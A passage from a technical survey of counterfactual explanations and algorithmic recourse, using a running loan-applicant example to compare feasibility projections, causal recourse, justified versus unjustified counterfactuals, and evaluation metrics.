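A search that alters features freely will often propose something the person can't afford. Lash and colleagues replace each such proposal with the closest change that respects the bounds and the budget, called its projection onto the feasible set. With squared costs, a proposed change $w_i$ becomes

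$$z_i = \frac{w_i}{1 + 2\lambda c_i}$$

where $c_i$ is the price in that direction. If the result breaks a bound, the algorithm moves it back to the bound. $\lambda$ is 0 when the proposal is affordable. Otherwise the algorithm looks for the $\lambda$ at which the cost equals the budget.

Suppose the loan applicant has a budget of 0.64 and the search produces the change (1.2, 1.6), which would require 4. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.75 divides both components by 2.5 and gives (0.48, 0.64). If savings can rise by at most 0.5, the projection limits the increase to 0.5 and uses the rest of the budget to raise income. The change is then (0.62, 0.5), which gives a score of 10.9.

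For smooth models, the earlier paper alternates between a step along the gradient and a projection. A random forest has no useful gradient, so the later paper uses random searches. In hill-climbing with local search, each round makes 15 copies of the best candidate so far and changes one randomly chosen feature in each. It then projects all 15 and keeps the best one if its predicted risk is lower than the current candidate's. The printed algorithm mistakenly adds the projected change to the current candidate, although the projection measures changes from the original input. Code that follows the printed version will count earlier changes twice and can exceed the budget.

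The genetic algorithm breeds candidates much as LORE does. It selects the best 40% of a population of 15 as parents, alters some of their offspring at random, and then projects all the offspring. A third method replaces the random alterations with a short local search around each offspring.

Lash and colleagues compared these three methods with two simple baselines. Both baselines change one feature as far as the limits allow, then move to another if any budget remains. One picks the most helpful feature each time, and the other takes the first randomly chosen feature that helps at all.

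### Students and heart patients

The first experiment used records of 649 students in a Portuguese language course and treated a final grade of C or lower as the bad outcome. With a budget of 3, the three random searches cut the average predicted probability of a bad outcome from about 70% to 62%, while both baselines failed. For one student, the genetic algorithm recommended more study, less drinking on weekdays and less time out with friends, which lowered the predicted probability from 70% to 50% with a budget of 5.

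The second used 110 features of 12,007 patients who were followed for ten years. With a budget of 2, the average predicted risk of cardiovascular disease fell from about 50% to between 30% and 35%, depending on the method. The starting figure is not typical of the patients in the study, because half of those tested were chosen for having developed the disease.

One patient's risk fell from 55% to under 30%, but this took 22 changes. Lash and colleagues suggest limiting the number of changes in future. The squared costs probably contributed to the high number. If 22 features are equally useful and have equal costs, dividing a budget evenly among them gains $\sqrt{22}$, or about 4.7, times as much as using it all on one.

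On the heart data, the baseline that accepts the first random feature that helps did best, and hill-climbing did worst. Lash and colleagues leave the reason for future work. Since such a crude method beat all three random searches, those searches evidently missed the largest reductions available within the budget, and the averages may understate what a better search could achieve on the same model.

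Lash and colleagues could not observe what would have happened to someone who followed the advice, so they scored each altered record with a second forest, trained on different people from the one that guided the search. This is a sensible guard against changes that only work on one model, but both forests were trained on the same kind of records. In the earlier paper, the most common recommendation for heart patients was to eat dark or whole-grain bread. If people who eat it are healthier because they are richer or exercise more, every model trained on such records will still predict a lower risk when the bread is added to someone's diet. The experiments therefore show how far feasible changes can move a prediction, but not how much disease they would prevent.

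### Recourse in linear models

*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) defines recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering features they can act on. It examines whether everyone who is refused could be approved by making such changes, and how hard those changes would be.

For a linear model with separate bounds on each feature, setting every changeable feature to its most favourable bound and computing the score shows whether any allowed change would produce the desired classification. The score of 10 at the start of this section was calculated this way, and because it is below 12, the applicant has no recourse. Finding the easiest action is harder when changes have to be whole numbers or satisfy logical conditions. Ustun and colleagues use an integer program for this, and in their experiments it took less than a tenth of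 a second per person to find the easiest action or prove that none exists.

Forbidding that combination of features and then solving again produces a list of alternatives called a flipset. Without limits, the loan applicant's flipset would have three entries: changing savings to 2.25, income to 2.67, or both to (1.6, 1.8).

To compare people, Ustun and colleagues measure cost in percentiles of the population. A cost of 0.2 means that the person has to move at least one feature by 20 percentiles. In one audit, they trained several credit models on 30,000 people, varying a penalty that makes a model use fewer features. The error rate hardly changed, but the median cost of recourse rose from 0.20 to 0.39 and some people lost recourse. The cause was a feature recording whether a person had ever defaulted on a loan, since a past default can't be undone. Ustun and colleagues suggest recording whether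 the person has defaulted recently instead.

Another audit tested a model trained only on people aged 35 and over, with the threshold adjusted so that it still approved 10% of people. The median cost for young adults was 0.66, compared with 0.14 for a model trained on everyone. A bank that checked only accuracy could miss both problems.

These audits are only as good as the list of permitted actions. One published flipset, for a 28-year-old, includes increasing the number of payments made 60 to 89 days late from zero to one. The model would count this in the applicant's favour, and no constraint in the integer program excluded it. Ustun and colleagues also point out that flipsets can do harm. If an applicant is likely to default, an action that gets them the loan without improving their ability to repay leaves them with a debt they can't afford.

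### Changing a feature and acting in the world

In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) raise a more basic objection. Adding a difference vector to someone's record changes only the features specified in the vector, but an action in the world can also change whatever depends on those features.

Their example is a person with a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000, whose bank approves a loan if salary plus five times the balance reaches $225,000. The nearest approved inputs have a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a raise to $85,000 also lifts the balance to $28,000, which is enough for approval because $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000.

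The same thing can happen in the loan example. Suppose each extra unit of income adds half a unit of savings. Raising income by 1 then adds 3 points directly and 2 through savings, which is enough for approval. If savings stayed fixed, income would have to rise by 1.67. The smaller raise takes income only to 2, which is within the pay ceiling. The applicant who seemed to have no recourse therefore has it when savings can't be raised directly but still grow with income.

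An action's side effects can also cancel its benefit. In another example from Karimi and colleagues, farmers move a rice paddy uphill because a model predicts a better yield there. But the higher site is colder, so the predicted yield may not improve after the move.

Karimi and colleagues calculate the effects of an action with a structural causal model, a set of equations that give each feature's value from its causes and a remainder for everything unobserved. The calculation has three steps, called abduction, action and prediction. For the loan applicant, let savings = 0.5 × income + $u$, where $u$ is the remainder.

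1. Abduction: work out the remainder from the applicant's current values. Since 1 = 0.5 × 1 + $u$, $u$ is 0.5.
2. Action: set income to 2.
3. Prediction: recompute savings, which gives 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 = 1.5. The score is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1.5 = 12.

*Generalized Inverse Classification* lacks the first step. Its formula replaces a person's indirect features with an estimate from similar people, even before the person changes anything. If applicants with income 1 average 1.5 in savings, the formula would set our applicant's savings to 1.5 and raise their score from 7 to 9. The formula also doesn't allow for a feature that a person can change directly and that responds to other features too, as savings often do.

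If the applicant can raise both income and savings directly, the search uses total effects instead of the model's weights. A unit of income is worth 5 points and a unit of savings 4. With squared costs, the cheapest plan is to raise income by 0.61 and save 0.49 beyond what the extra income adds to savings. This plan has a cost of 0.61, compared with 1 for the plan found without accounting for the effect of income on savings.

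Karimi and colleagues tested the idea on German credit data. For a 32-year-old man who had asked for $1,938, the nearest counterfactual required him to be six years older. Their method recommended waiting one year and asking for $800 less, which by their measure took 42% less effort. Across 50 refused applicants, following the nearest counterfactual took on average 39% more effort than following their recommendation when the model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree.

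These figures show how much the method reduces cost if its causal equations are right. Karimi and colleagues fitted the equations to the data by linear regression, then assumed they were correct when comparing costs. Their method also minimises cost over a set of actions that includes the ordinary advice, so under those assumptions its cost couldn't have been higher.

### What a causal model can promise

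The main weakness of the approach, as Karimi and colleagues acknowledge, is that the true causal model is rarely known. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) summarises later results showing that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full model, but that a probabilistic method can make it likely given only a diagram of which features affect which. Karimi and colleagues reply that advice based on the difference vector, which ignores causes, still makes a causal assumption, either that no feature affects another or that people can hold the other features fixed without effort.

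That assumption can make an impossible goal look easy. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a lender that approves anyone whose income exceeds their spending by at least 1. An applicant with income 1 and spending 0.5 seems to need 0.5 more income. But if spending rises by $\alpha$ for each unit of income, the applicant needs

$$\frac{1}{2(1 - \alpha)}$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.6 this is 1.25, and with $\alpha$ at 1 or more no raise is large enough.

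Plečko and colleagues also object to the three-step calculation because it assumes that everything unobserved stays the same until the person reapplies. They compare reapplying to resitting an exam after getting help from the teaching staff. The student's ability is probably the same, but their sleep and stress may have changed. If a car repair lowers our applicant's $u$ from 0.5 to 0.4, raising income to 2 gives savings of 1.4 and a score of 11.6, so the bank refuses again.

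This means that a recommended change succeeds only with some probability. Suppose $u$ varies normally around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. An income increase of 1 then gives the applicant an even chance, and a 95% chance requires an increase of about 1.13, which the pay ceiling rules out. Plečko and colleagues propose using records of the same people before and after they act to learn how closely a person's first and second outcomes are related. Such records would test the advice much more directly than a second model does. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) still uses the older three-step method, which holds the unobserved factors fixed.

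Even if the decision is forecast correctly, the person may not be better off. In *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) give the example of opening dummy credit card accounts, which raises a credit score without improving the ability to repay. If many people do this, the score predicts repayment less well, the lender retrains the model, and the advice stops working. They therefore include the effect of each action on the true outcome and choose the model and the advice together. They report that, on real and semi-synthetic credit data, this reduced the incentive to game the model.

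*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) distinguishes ordinary counterfactual explanations from causal recourse and from improvement-focused recourse, which aims to change the true outcome as well as the prediction. For a loan, improvement-focused recourse seems the best advice, since it serves both the borrower and the lender. It also requires the most knowledge, both of what makes people repay and of how the features affect each other.

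### When no feasible change exists

If a search returns nothing, the user should know whether no feasible change exists or the search missed it. As with optimality, an exact solver can settle this question, unlike a random search. *Responsiveness Verification* (2025) needs only black-box access to the model. It samples the changes open to a person, including indirect ones, and gives a statistical guarantee. For example, if the bank refuses all of 300 randomly drawn feasible changes, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the feasible changes would succeed, though a rare successful change could still exist.

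A proof of infeasibility holds only for the limits it assumes, so the report should state them. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) warns that bounds that are too loose can make recourse depend on unrealistic changes, and bounds that are too tight can rule it out prematurely. Our applicant could be told: "With savings fixed at 1 and income at most 2, the highest score you can reach is 10, and approval requires 12." It would help to add how far the limits would have to be relaxed. An income of 2.67 would be enough with savings still at 1, and so would savings of 1.5 with income at 2. The nearest approved input, (1.6, 1.8), still explains the refusal, but the report should not present it as advice.

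The operator of the model also needs to know when a person can't change their prediction, since others are often in the same position. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (2025) calls a prediction fixed if no feasible action changes it, and a region confined if everyone in it has a fixed prediction. If no applicant can change their savings and nobody's income can exceed 2, everyone with savings below 1.5 is in a confined region. The bank can look for such regions before it uses the model, and may decide to replace a feature, as Ustun and colleagues suggest for past defaults.

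A true reason for a refusal doesn't always help the person reverse it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) describes an applicant for public housing who fails two rules, one on family assets and one on owning property. Both reasons are correct, but fixing only one leaves the applicant refused, so the explanation has to give both. The paper also excludes changes to the request itself. By that standard, Karimi's advice to borrow $800 less is an offer of a different loan, and a report should label it as one.

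*CERBO* (2026) certifies recourse for boosted trees at a rate the user requests, such as a given share of the people refused. The guarantee covers the population as a whole, so a particular person may have no recourse, and the rate may differ between groups. When the method fails to certify an action for someone, a successful action may still exist.

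## When the nearest input lies away from the data

A change can satisfy every limit on what a person can do and still produce an input that resembles no real case. The first of Laugel's two examples uses the support vector machine that tells handwritten 8s from 9s. Someone turning an 8 into a 9 by hand would probably erase the lower left of the bottom loop. Growing Spheres instead alters pixels scattered across the image, producing a noisy 8 that the model classifies as a 9.

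The second example uses two measurements of iris flowers from three species. Each training flower influences the support vector machine only in its immediate surroundings, so the model overfits, following individual training cases too closely. For a flower at the edge of the data, Growing Spheres returns an enemy in a region that contains no flowers. The model assigns a class to every input, even where it had no training examples.

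### The same search as an attack

The noisy 8 resembles an adversarial example because of how it was found. In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Freiesleben points out that researchers can find both by minimising the same kind of sum, the one that Wachter and colleagues use to balance distance against the gap between the model's output and a target. Neither term depends on whether the model classifies the new input correctly. If a lender's model counts pets, for example, the search might find that an applicant with two more pets would get the loan. The applicant could read this as an explanation, or could falsely claim two more pets on the form.

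With images, the search tends to find the model's mistakes. Possible images vastly outnumber training images, and real images of different digits lie far apart. The nearest input that the model assigns to another class is therefore likely to be unlike any training image, and the model's prediction for it is unreliable.

Small changes to many pixels also add up. For example, a linear model of a 784-pixel image might give every pixel a weight of 1 or −1. Changing each pixel by 0.01 in the direction that favors the other class then moves the score by 7.84, as much as switching almost eight pixels between black and white.

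Researchers disagree about why adversarial examples exist. Some blame regions with little data, and others blame the model's linear behavior. Ilyas and colleagues argue instead that models rely on patterns that predict the class but that people don't use. If they are right, a strange-looking input that is the nearest one classified differently may reveal something the model has learned, and not just a gap in its training.

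### What separates an explanation from an attack

One proposal distinguishes counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples by their aims: an explainer wants the reader to notice the change, while an attacker wants to hide it. Freiesleben replies that these aims can overlap. An applicant may want a counterfactual to deceive the bank, and a developer may study adversarial examples to improve a model. Since the aim depends on who uses the input, one person could use it as an explanation and another could use the same input as an attack.

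Perceptibility also fails to distinguish explanations from attacks. The changes to Laugel's 8 are plainly visible, but the model still gets the digit wrong. The choice of distance doesn't distinguish them either, because researchers have used l0 and l1 to keep explanations short and also to make attacks hard to see.

Browne and Swift (2020) propose that counterfactual explanations differ from adversarial examples in what the features mean. A reader can understand a change in income, but not a list of changed pixels. This describes many cases well, but researchers have since attacked models that use tabular data and produced readable counterfactuals for images.

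Freiesleben instead distinguishes adversarial examples from counterfactuals by whether the model misclassifies the new input. In Freiesleben's definition, a counterfactual is a nearest enemy. An adversarial input is any $e$ with $d(x, e) < r$, $f(e) \neq f(x)$ and $f(e) \neq y_e$, where $y_e$ is the true class of $e$ and $r$ is the largest distance the attacker will accept. A classifier that never made a mistake would therefore have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. For instance, any change that led it to classify a 3 as a 9 would have produced a real 9.

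The second difference is that a counterfactual must be as close as possible to the original input, whereas an attack only has to be close enough. Freiesleben requires the closest input because a more distant one may include changes that played no part in the result. If a counterfactual changes an applicant's gender along with her income, she may conclude that gender mattered when changing her income alone would have changed the decision.

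The definitions overlap because the nearest enemy can also be misclassified. The noisy 8 is still an 8, so it counts as adversarial if $r$ is large enough. If no flower has the iris enemy's measurements, that enemy has no true class and can't be adversarial under Freiesleben's definition. In the loan example, the true class of (1.6, 1.8) depends on whether an imaginary applicant would repay. Misclassification is a sensible way to separate the concepts, but users often can't use it to decide whether to trust a particular enemy.

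### Justified enemies

Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, propose a test that needs true classes only for the training data. An enemy $e$ is justified if a continuous path joins it to a training case $a$ of the same predicted class, the model classifies $a$ correctly, and the path never leaves that class. Formally, there must be a continuous function $\gamma$ from $[0, 1]$ to the feature space with

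$$\gamma(0) = a, \qquad \gamma(1) = e, \qquad f(\gamma(t)) = f(e) \;\text{ for all } t \in [0, 1]$$

The path may bend. Its purpose is to link the enemy to something the model got right for what may be similar reasons.

Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a model that makes the same decisions, except that it also approves anyone with income between 1.2 and 1.4 and savings between 1.1 and 1.3. No past applicant had such values. The refused applicant's nearest enemy is now (1.2, 1.1), at a distance of 0.22 instead of 1. This enemy is unjustified because every path from it to a real approved applicant passes through points the model refuses. The point (1.6, 1.8) is justified if the bank correctly approved someone at (2, 2), because every point on the straight line between them scores at least 12.

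A justified enemy can still be absurd. An income of −4 and savings of 6 score exactly 12, and a straight line joins this point to (2, 2) without leaving the approved region. Laugel found the same weakness with images. He trained a neural network on handwritten digits and produced 1,000 adversarial examples by changing pixels along the network's gradient. For each one, he found the nearest correctly classified real image of the digit the network classified it as, and tested 10,000 points on the line between them. The network gave all the points on each line the same class, so by this check all 1,000 adversarial examples were justified.

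A separate test is therefore needed for whether an enemy resembles real cases. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*, compare its distance from the nearest real case with that case's distance from its own nearest neighbour:

$$P(e) = \frac{d(e, a_0)}{\min_{a \neq a_0} d(a_0, a)}$$

The real cases in this formula must all be correctly classified members of the enemy's class, and $a_0$ is the one nearest to $e$. If the bank's approved applicants include (2, 2) and (2.3, 2.4), which are 0.5 apart, $P$ is 0.9 for (1.6, 1.8) and 14.4 for (−4, 6). For one iris flower, Growing Spheres produced an enemy with a score of 0.82, while the enemy from Lash's hill-climbing method scored 12.98. The score is undefined if $a_0$ has an exact duplicate in the data, because the denominator is then zero.

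### Looking for unjustified regions

Laugel and colleagues built a procedure called Local Risk Assessment (LRA) to check whether a given input has unjustified enemies around it. LRA requires the training data, so it is a diagnostic tool for researchers and developers rather than a way to explain decisions to users.

An exact check would have to test infinitely many points on a path, so LRA uses chains of points. Two enemies count as connected if one can get from one to the other through enemies of the same class in steps shorter than a small distance $\varepsilon$. The procedure works as follows:

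1. Find $a_0$, the nearest training case that the model correctly puts in another class, and draw a ball around $x$ that just reaches it.
2. Draw $n$ random points in the ball and keep those that the model puts in the same class as $a_0$.
3. Group these points and $a_0$ into connected clusters, using a standard clustering algorithm called DBSCAN. The cluster that contains $a_0$ is justified.
4. If other clusters remain, find the next nearest correctly classified case of that class, $a_1$. Draw points in the layer between the distances of $a_0$ and $a_1$, and see whether they connect any of these clusters to a real case.
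5. Continue outwards, one real case at a time. A cluster that stops growing without reaching a real case is an enclosed, unjustified pocket.

The procedure counts the justified points $n_J$ and the unjustified points $n_U$ from the first ball, and reports two scores:

$$S_x = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } n_U > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad R_x = \frac{n_U}{n_U + n_J}$$

In the loan example with the extra square, $a_0$ is (2, 2) and the ball has a radius of 1.41. The square has an area of 0.04, and the ordinary approved region inside the ball has an area of 0.57. $S_x$ is therefore 1 and $R_x$ is about 0.07.

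An $R_x$ of 0.07 means that a random enemy in the ball has a 7% chance of being unjustified, but a search for the nearest enemy doesn't choose at random. The square is much closer to the applicant than the rest of the approved region, so Growing Spheres with a few hundred points per layer would almost certainly return an enemy inside the square. $R_x$ can therefore greatly understate the risk of an unjustified result for methods that look for the nearest enemy.

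The result also depends on $n$ and $\varepsilon$. With too few points, LRA may miss a small pocket. Laugel sets $\varepsilon$ to the largest gap between any sampled enemy and its nearest neighbour, and averages ten runs because one stray point can make this value far too large. This works well in two dimensions, but with 58 features, even a million random points in a ball would typically be about nine-tenths of the ball's radius from their nearest neighbours. LRA could then merge two regions or split one, so its results are much less certain with many features.

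### Which models create them

Laugel ran LRA on six datasets with five kinds of classifier: random forests, support vector machines, boosted trees, naive Bayes (which assumes that features are independent within each class) and k-nearest neighbours (which classifies by a vote among the most similar training cases). The table shows the share of test cases with at least one unjustified region nearby.

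| Dataset | Random forest | Support vector machine | Boosted trees | Naive Bayes | k-nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 37% | 0% | 5% | 0% | 2% |
| Wine | 21% | 8% | 15% | 8% | 15% |
| Boston housing | 63% | 29% | 62% | 44% | 25% |
| German credit | 93% | 76% | 93% | 27% | 92% |
| Online news | 85% | 72% | 86% | 57% | 68% |
| Recidivism | 81% | 50% | 61% | 36% | 73% |

Many test cases may be near the same pocket, so these figures do not mean that the models contain many pockets. Pockets also vary in size. On the German credit data, the average $R_x$ was 0.44 for the random forest but only 0.10 for the support vector machine, although both had an unjustified region near most test cases.

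Some models can't create unjustified regions. A logistic regression has two regions separated by a flat boundary, and each normally contains correctly classified cases. A decision tree gives each leaf the majority class of the training cases in it, so every leaf has at least one case to justify it. But a forest adds up the votes of many trees, and the regions where their leaves overlap may contain no training cases. This is probably why forests and boosted trees did worst on average.

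Overfitting contributes to the problem but doesn't fully explain it. In one half-moons example, limiting the trees to 10 levels instead of 14 joined a pocket to the main region. On the Boston data, deeper trees and more sharply local support vector machines generally had higher risk. But a classifier that copies the class of the single nearest training case overfits heavily yet has no unjustified regions, because each case justifies the area around it. Taking a vote among three neighbours reduces overfitting but can create pockets.

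### Whether searches fall into them

The second procedure, Vulnerability Evaluation (VE), tests the enemies that search methods return. It uses LRA to select inputs with $R_x$ of at least 0.25, then runs the search method on them. VE draws a ball around each resulting enemy, extending to the nearest correctly classified training case of the enemy's class. It samples points in the ball, clusters those of that class, and checks whether the enemy and the real case are in the same cluster. If they aren't, it works outwards through more distant real cases, as LRA does. If it can't connect the enemy to any of them, the enemy is unjustified.

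Laugel used VE to compare three methods on random forests. He ran only the first stage of Growing Spheres, because the second stage resets features and could move an enemy into another region. He also adapted LORE to return a single input instead of a rule. The distances are averages computed on rescaled data.

| Dataset | Growing Spheres: unjustified | Distance | Hill-climbing: unjustified | Distance | Adapted LORE: unjustified | Distance |
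|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 33% | 0.48 | 17% | 0.45 | 17% | 1.19 |
| Boston housing | 16% | 0.84 | 14% | 1.99 | 0% | 1.58 |
| German credit | 41% | 0.82 | 35% | 1.78 | 0% | 1.57 |
| Online news | 70% | 1.68 | 54% | 1.81 | 23% | 1.74 |
| Recidivism | 30% | 0.70 | 9% | 0.89 | 2% | 1.23 |

Growing Spheres returned the largest share of unjustified enemies on every dataset and the closest enemies on all but one. Laugel sees a trade-off between closeness and justification, which makes sense because a method that returns the first enemy it finds will stop at any region of the other class it reaches, even one isolated from the data. The size of the problem is less certain, because the thesis reports 30% unjustified enemies with Growing Spheres on the recidivism data, while Laugel and colleagues had earlier reported only 6%.

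Hill-climbing looks for the highest predicted probability of the other class, but its results suggest that a model can be very confident in a region where it has no correctly classified cases. A high probability is therefore poor evidence that an enemy is justified.

The percentages apply only to inputs that LRA marked as risky, so they aren't rates for all predictions. In a smaller test on every test flower in a two-feature iris dataset, Laugel and colleagues found that 17.8% of enemies were unconnected to real cases. For this test, they deliberately chose a support vector machine that fitted its training data too closely.

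### Staying near real cases

The simplest remedy is to choose the enemy from the data. If $X'$ is the set of real cases that the model correctly puts in another class, the search becomes

$$e = \arg\min_{a \in X'} c(x, a)$$

The result is automatically justified, because it is itself a correctly classified case, but it is further away. The loan applicant would get (2, 2), at a distance of 1.41 instead of 1. The gap can be far larger with a forest. If MACE's 97% saving in distance on the credit data held for every applicant, the nearest real case would be over 30 times as far away as the input MACE finds. Showing an applicant a real case would also reveal another customer's details.

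Much of this distance can easily be recovered by starting from the real case, moving in small steps along a straight line towards the applicant, and stopping at the last approved point before the first refusal. From (2, 2), this leads to (1.71, 1.71), which is only 1.01 from the applicant and is justified by the approved part of the line connecting it to the real case. The search also avoids the unjustified square, because the line reaches it only after passing through refusals. The method needs one correctly classified real case and some extra predictions, and the steps must be small enough not to jump over a narrow region of refusals.

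Another remedy adds a penalty for being far from the data:

$$\min_{e} \; c(x, e) + \mu \min_{a \in X'} d(e, a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(e) \neq f(x)$$

Freiesleben cites several methods that account for the distance to the nearest training case, including DACE (Kanamori and colleagues, 2020). The weight $\mu$ can be hard to choose. With straight-line distance in the loan example, any $\mu$ below 1 leaves the answer inside the unjustified square, and any $\mu$ above 1 moves it all the way to (2, 2). A fixed limit works better here. If the enemy must be within 0.5 of a correctly approved applicant, the search returns (1.6, 1.8), which is no further away than the answer under the original rule. But a pocket beside a real case would still pass this test.

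The penalty can use an estimate $\hat{p}(e)$ of how densely real cases surround the enemy, rather than the distance to one case, for example by adding $-\mu \log \hat{p}(e)$ to the objective. The estimate should come from cases in the enemy's class. Otherwise, an enemy classified as approved could get a low penalty because many refused applicants surround it.

Distance and density describe where the enemy is, but they don't show whether there is a realistic way to get there. FACE, published by Poyiadzi and colleagues in 2020, therefore looks for a path through the data. It connects pairs of real cases that are close to each other and gives each connection a cost such as

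$$w_{ij} = -\log \hat{p}\!\left(\frac{x_i + x_j}{2}\right) d(x_i, x_j)$$

A step through a sparse region has a higher weight than an equally long step through a dense one. A shortest-path algorithm then finds the route with the lowest total weight from $x$ to a real case that has the wanted class and lies in a dense enough region.

Suppose there are few applicants between (1, 1) and (2, 2), and the estimated density there is 0.05. The direct step has a weighted length of 3.0 × 1.41, or about 4.2. Suppose there is also an approved applicant at (1, 2.5) and a refused one at (1, 1.8), with a density of 0.3 along the way. The route through (1, 1.8) to (1, 2.5) has a weighted length of 1.2 × 1.5, or 1.8. FACE would choose this route, although its endpoint is slightly further away. The search requires a dataset that the bank may be unwilling to share, and density is hard to estimate with many features.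 A path through dense data also may not be one that any single person has followed.

A fourth approach trains a generative model to produce inputs that resemble the data. The generator $G$ turns a short list of numbers $z$, called a latent code, into a complete input. The search then changes the code instead of the features:

$$\min_{z} \; c(x, G(z)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(G(z)) \neq f(x)$$

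If income and savings were always equal in the training data, a generator might learn to produce only inputs of the form $(z, z)$. Under the bank's original formula, the nearest approved input the generator could produce would again be (1.71, 1.71), at a distance of 1.01. For digits, a generator would similarly limit the search to images that look like digits, which Laugel suggests as a way to avoid the noisy 8.

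Training the generator requires suitable data, but running the search afterwards requires only the generator and the model's predictions. If the generator can't reproduce $x$ exactly, part of the difference vector will come from the generator's error and have nothing to do with the decision. And because the generator is trained without information about the classifier's mistakes, it can still produce an input inside an unjustified pocket. For example, if the bank's model has the extra square, the nearest approved input of the form $(z, z)$ is (1.2, 1.2), which lies inside that square.

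All four approaches need data or something trained on data, but Laugel designed Growing Spheres for users who have neither. Even so, Laugel and colleagues concluded in 2019 that using training cases seemed necessary to keep explanations faithful to the data.

### A correct report of a faulty model

Laugel defends the noisy 8 by arguing that Growing Spheres explains the classifier's decision, not the reality the classifier approximates. The model does classify that image as a 9. If pixels far from the digit can change the classification, the explanation has revealed a fault in the model.

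The enemy at (1.2, 1.1) would help the bank's engineers find the square where the model approves people for no good reason. A search restricted to points within 0.5 of a correctly approved applicant would return (1.6, 1.8) instead and would not reveal the fault. Laugel suggests that explanation methods without access to data may be most useful for this kind of debugging.

The advice is true for the applicant, because the current model will approve the loan if they raise their income to 1.2 and their savings to 1.1. But if they do better than advised and reach an income of 1.5 and savings of 1.3, the bank will refuse them, because they have gone past the square and still score only 9.7. The advice also stops working if the bank retrains the model and the square disappears. Laugel and colleagues warn that an explanation with no basis in real cases could be dangerous in medicine, because a physician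 may use it to choose a treatment.

A bank that has the data can run the search with and without a plausibility constraint, then give applicants the constrained answer and its engineers both. In the loan example, the nearest enemy is 0.22 away and the nearest enemy close to real cases is 1 away. A gap that large could simply mean the data are sparse there, but it gives the engineers a specific region to check.

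## Measuring and comparing search methods

Researchers score search methods on several measures, and which method comes out ahead depends on the measures they choose.

### Three answers to one refusal

Suppose three methods each explain the refusal of the applicant with income 1 and savings 1 by returning a different approved input. The bank has approved real applicants at (2, 2) and (1, 2.5), and this applicant can't change their income.

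| Measure | (1.6, 1.8) | (1, 2.25) | (1, 2.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance (l2) | **1.00** | 1.25 | 1.30 |
| Sum of changes (l1) | 1.40 | **1.25** | 1.30 |
| Features changed | 2 | **1** | **1** |
| Fixed features changed | 1 | **0** | **0** |
| Distance to nearest approved applicant | 0.45 | 0.25 | **0.20** |
| Points above the threshold | 0 | 0 | **0.2** |

Each of the three answers is best on at least one measure. The answer (1, 2.3) is further away than (1, 2.25) by both distances, but it is the only one the bank would still approve if it raised the threshold to 12.1.

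### What each measure can hide

Validity, or the success rate, is the share of inputs for which a method returns an input that the model really puts in the other class. With $N$ inputs $x_i$ and answers $e_i$,

$$V = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[f(e_i) \neq f(x_i)]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a success and 0 for a wrong or missing answer. It matters what one divides by. If a method gives answers to 60 of 100 people and 57 of the answers work, its validity is 95% among the answers but 57% among the people. High validity is also easy to achieve on its own. A method that told every refused applicant to reach an income and savings of 100 would never fail.

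Average distance and sparsity usually cover only the set $S$ of successes, as they do in *FlowCF*:

$$D = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} c(x_i, e_i), \qquad L = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} \|e_i - x_i\|_0$$

Averaging distance only over the cases where a method succeeds makes methods that fail on hard cases look better. Suppose the nearest differently classified inputs for four applicants are at distances 1, 1, 1 and 5. A method that finds all four exactly has an average distance of 2. Another method overshoots by 20% on the first three and finds nothing for the fourth, so its average is 1.2, which looks better even though it did worse for every applicant. Comparing the methods only on the three applicants for whom both found an answer gives fairer averages of 1 and 1.2.

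Some search methods fail to find a differently classified input in many cases. In *Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations* (2026), the Glacier method made changes roughly half as large as those of the paper's own method on one dataset, but it succeeded on only 36% of inputs, compared with 100% for the paper's method. *Multi-SpaCE* (2025) found success rates below 10% for some time-series methods. It argues that validity, meaning that the new input is in fact classified differently, should be a requirement rather than one score among several.

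Counting changed features treats tiny and enormous changes alike. *CARLA* (Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues, 2021), a software library for comparing methods, also measures redundancy, the number of changed features that could each be reset alone without losing the new class. Redundancy can overcount the unnecessary changes. From (3, 3), the bank would still approve if either income or savings went back to 1, so the redundancy is 2, but resetting both would lead to a refusal.

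For constraints, the usual measure is the average number of fixed features that an answer changes. With $U$ as the set of fixed features,

$$C = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} \sum_{k \in U} \mathbf{1}[e_{ik} \neq x_{ik}]$$

This count does not include changes that are allowed but unrealistically large. In a 2022 survey of search methods, Guidotti describes a simple way to repair violations by copying the original values back into the fixed features and then checking the class again. The check is essential because restoring the original values can change the class. Restoring our applicant's income turns (2, 2) into (1, 2), which scores 11.

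Measures of how well the data support an enemy need particular care, because two benchmarks use the name yNN for different things. In CARLA, it is the share of the enemy's five nearest neighbours that the model puts in the enemy's class, so higher is better. Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026), in *RecourseBench*, use the average distance to the nearest training cases, so lower is better. For one enemy $e$ with neighbours $z_1$ to $z_5$, the two measures are

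$$\frac{1}{5} \sum_{j=1}^{5} \mathbf{1}[f(z_j) = f(e)] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{5} \sum_{j=1}^{5} \|e - z_j\|_2$$

If the bank approved its five richest applicants, CARLA's version would give the absurd input (100, 100) a perfect score. RecourseBench's version would penalise that input, but could give a good score to an enemy surrounded by refused applicants.

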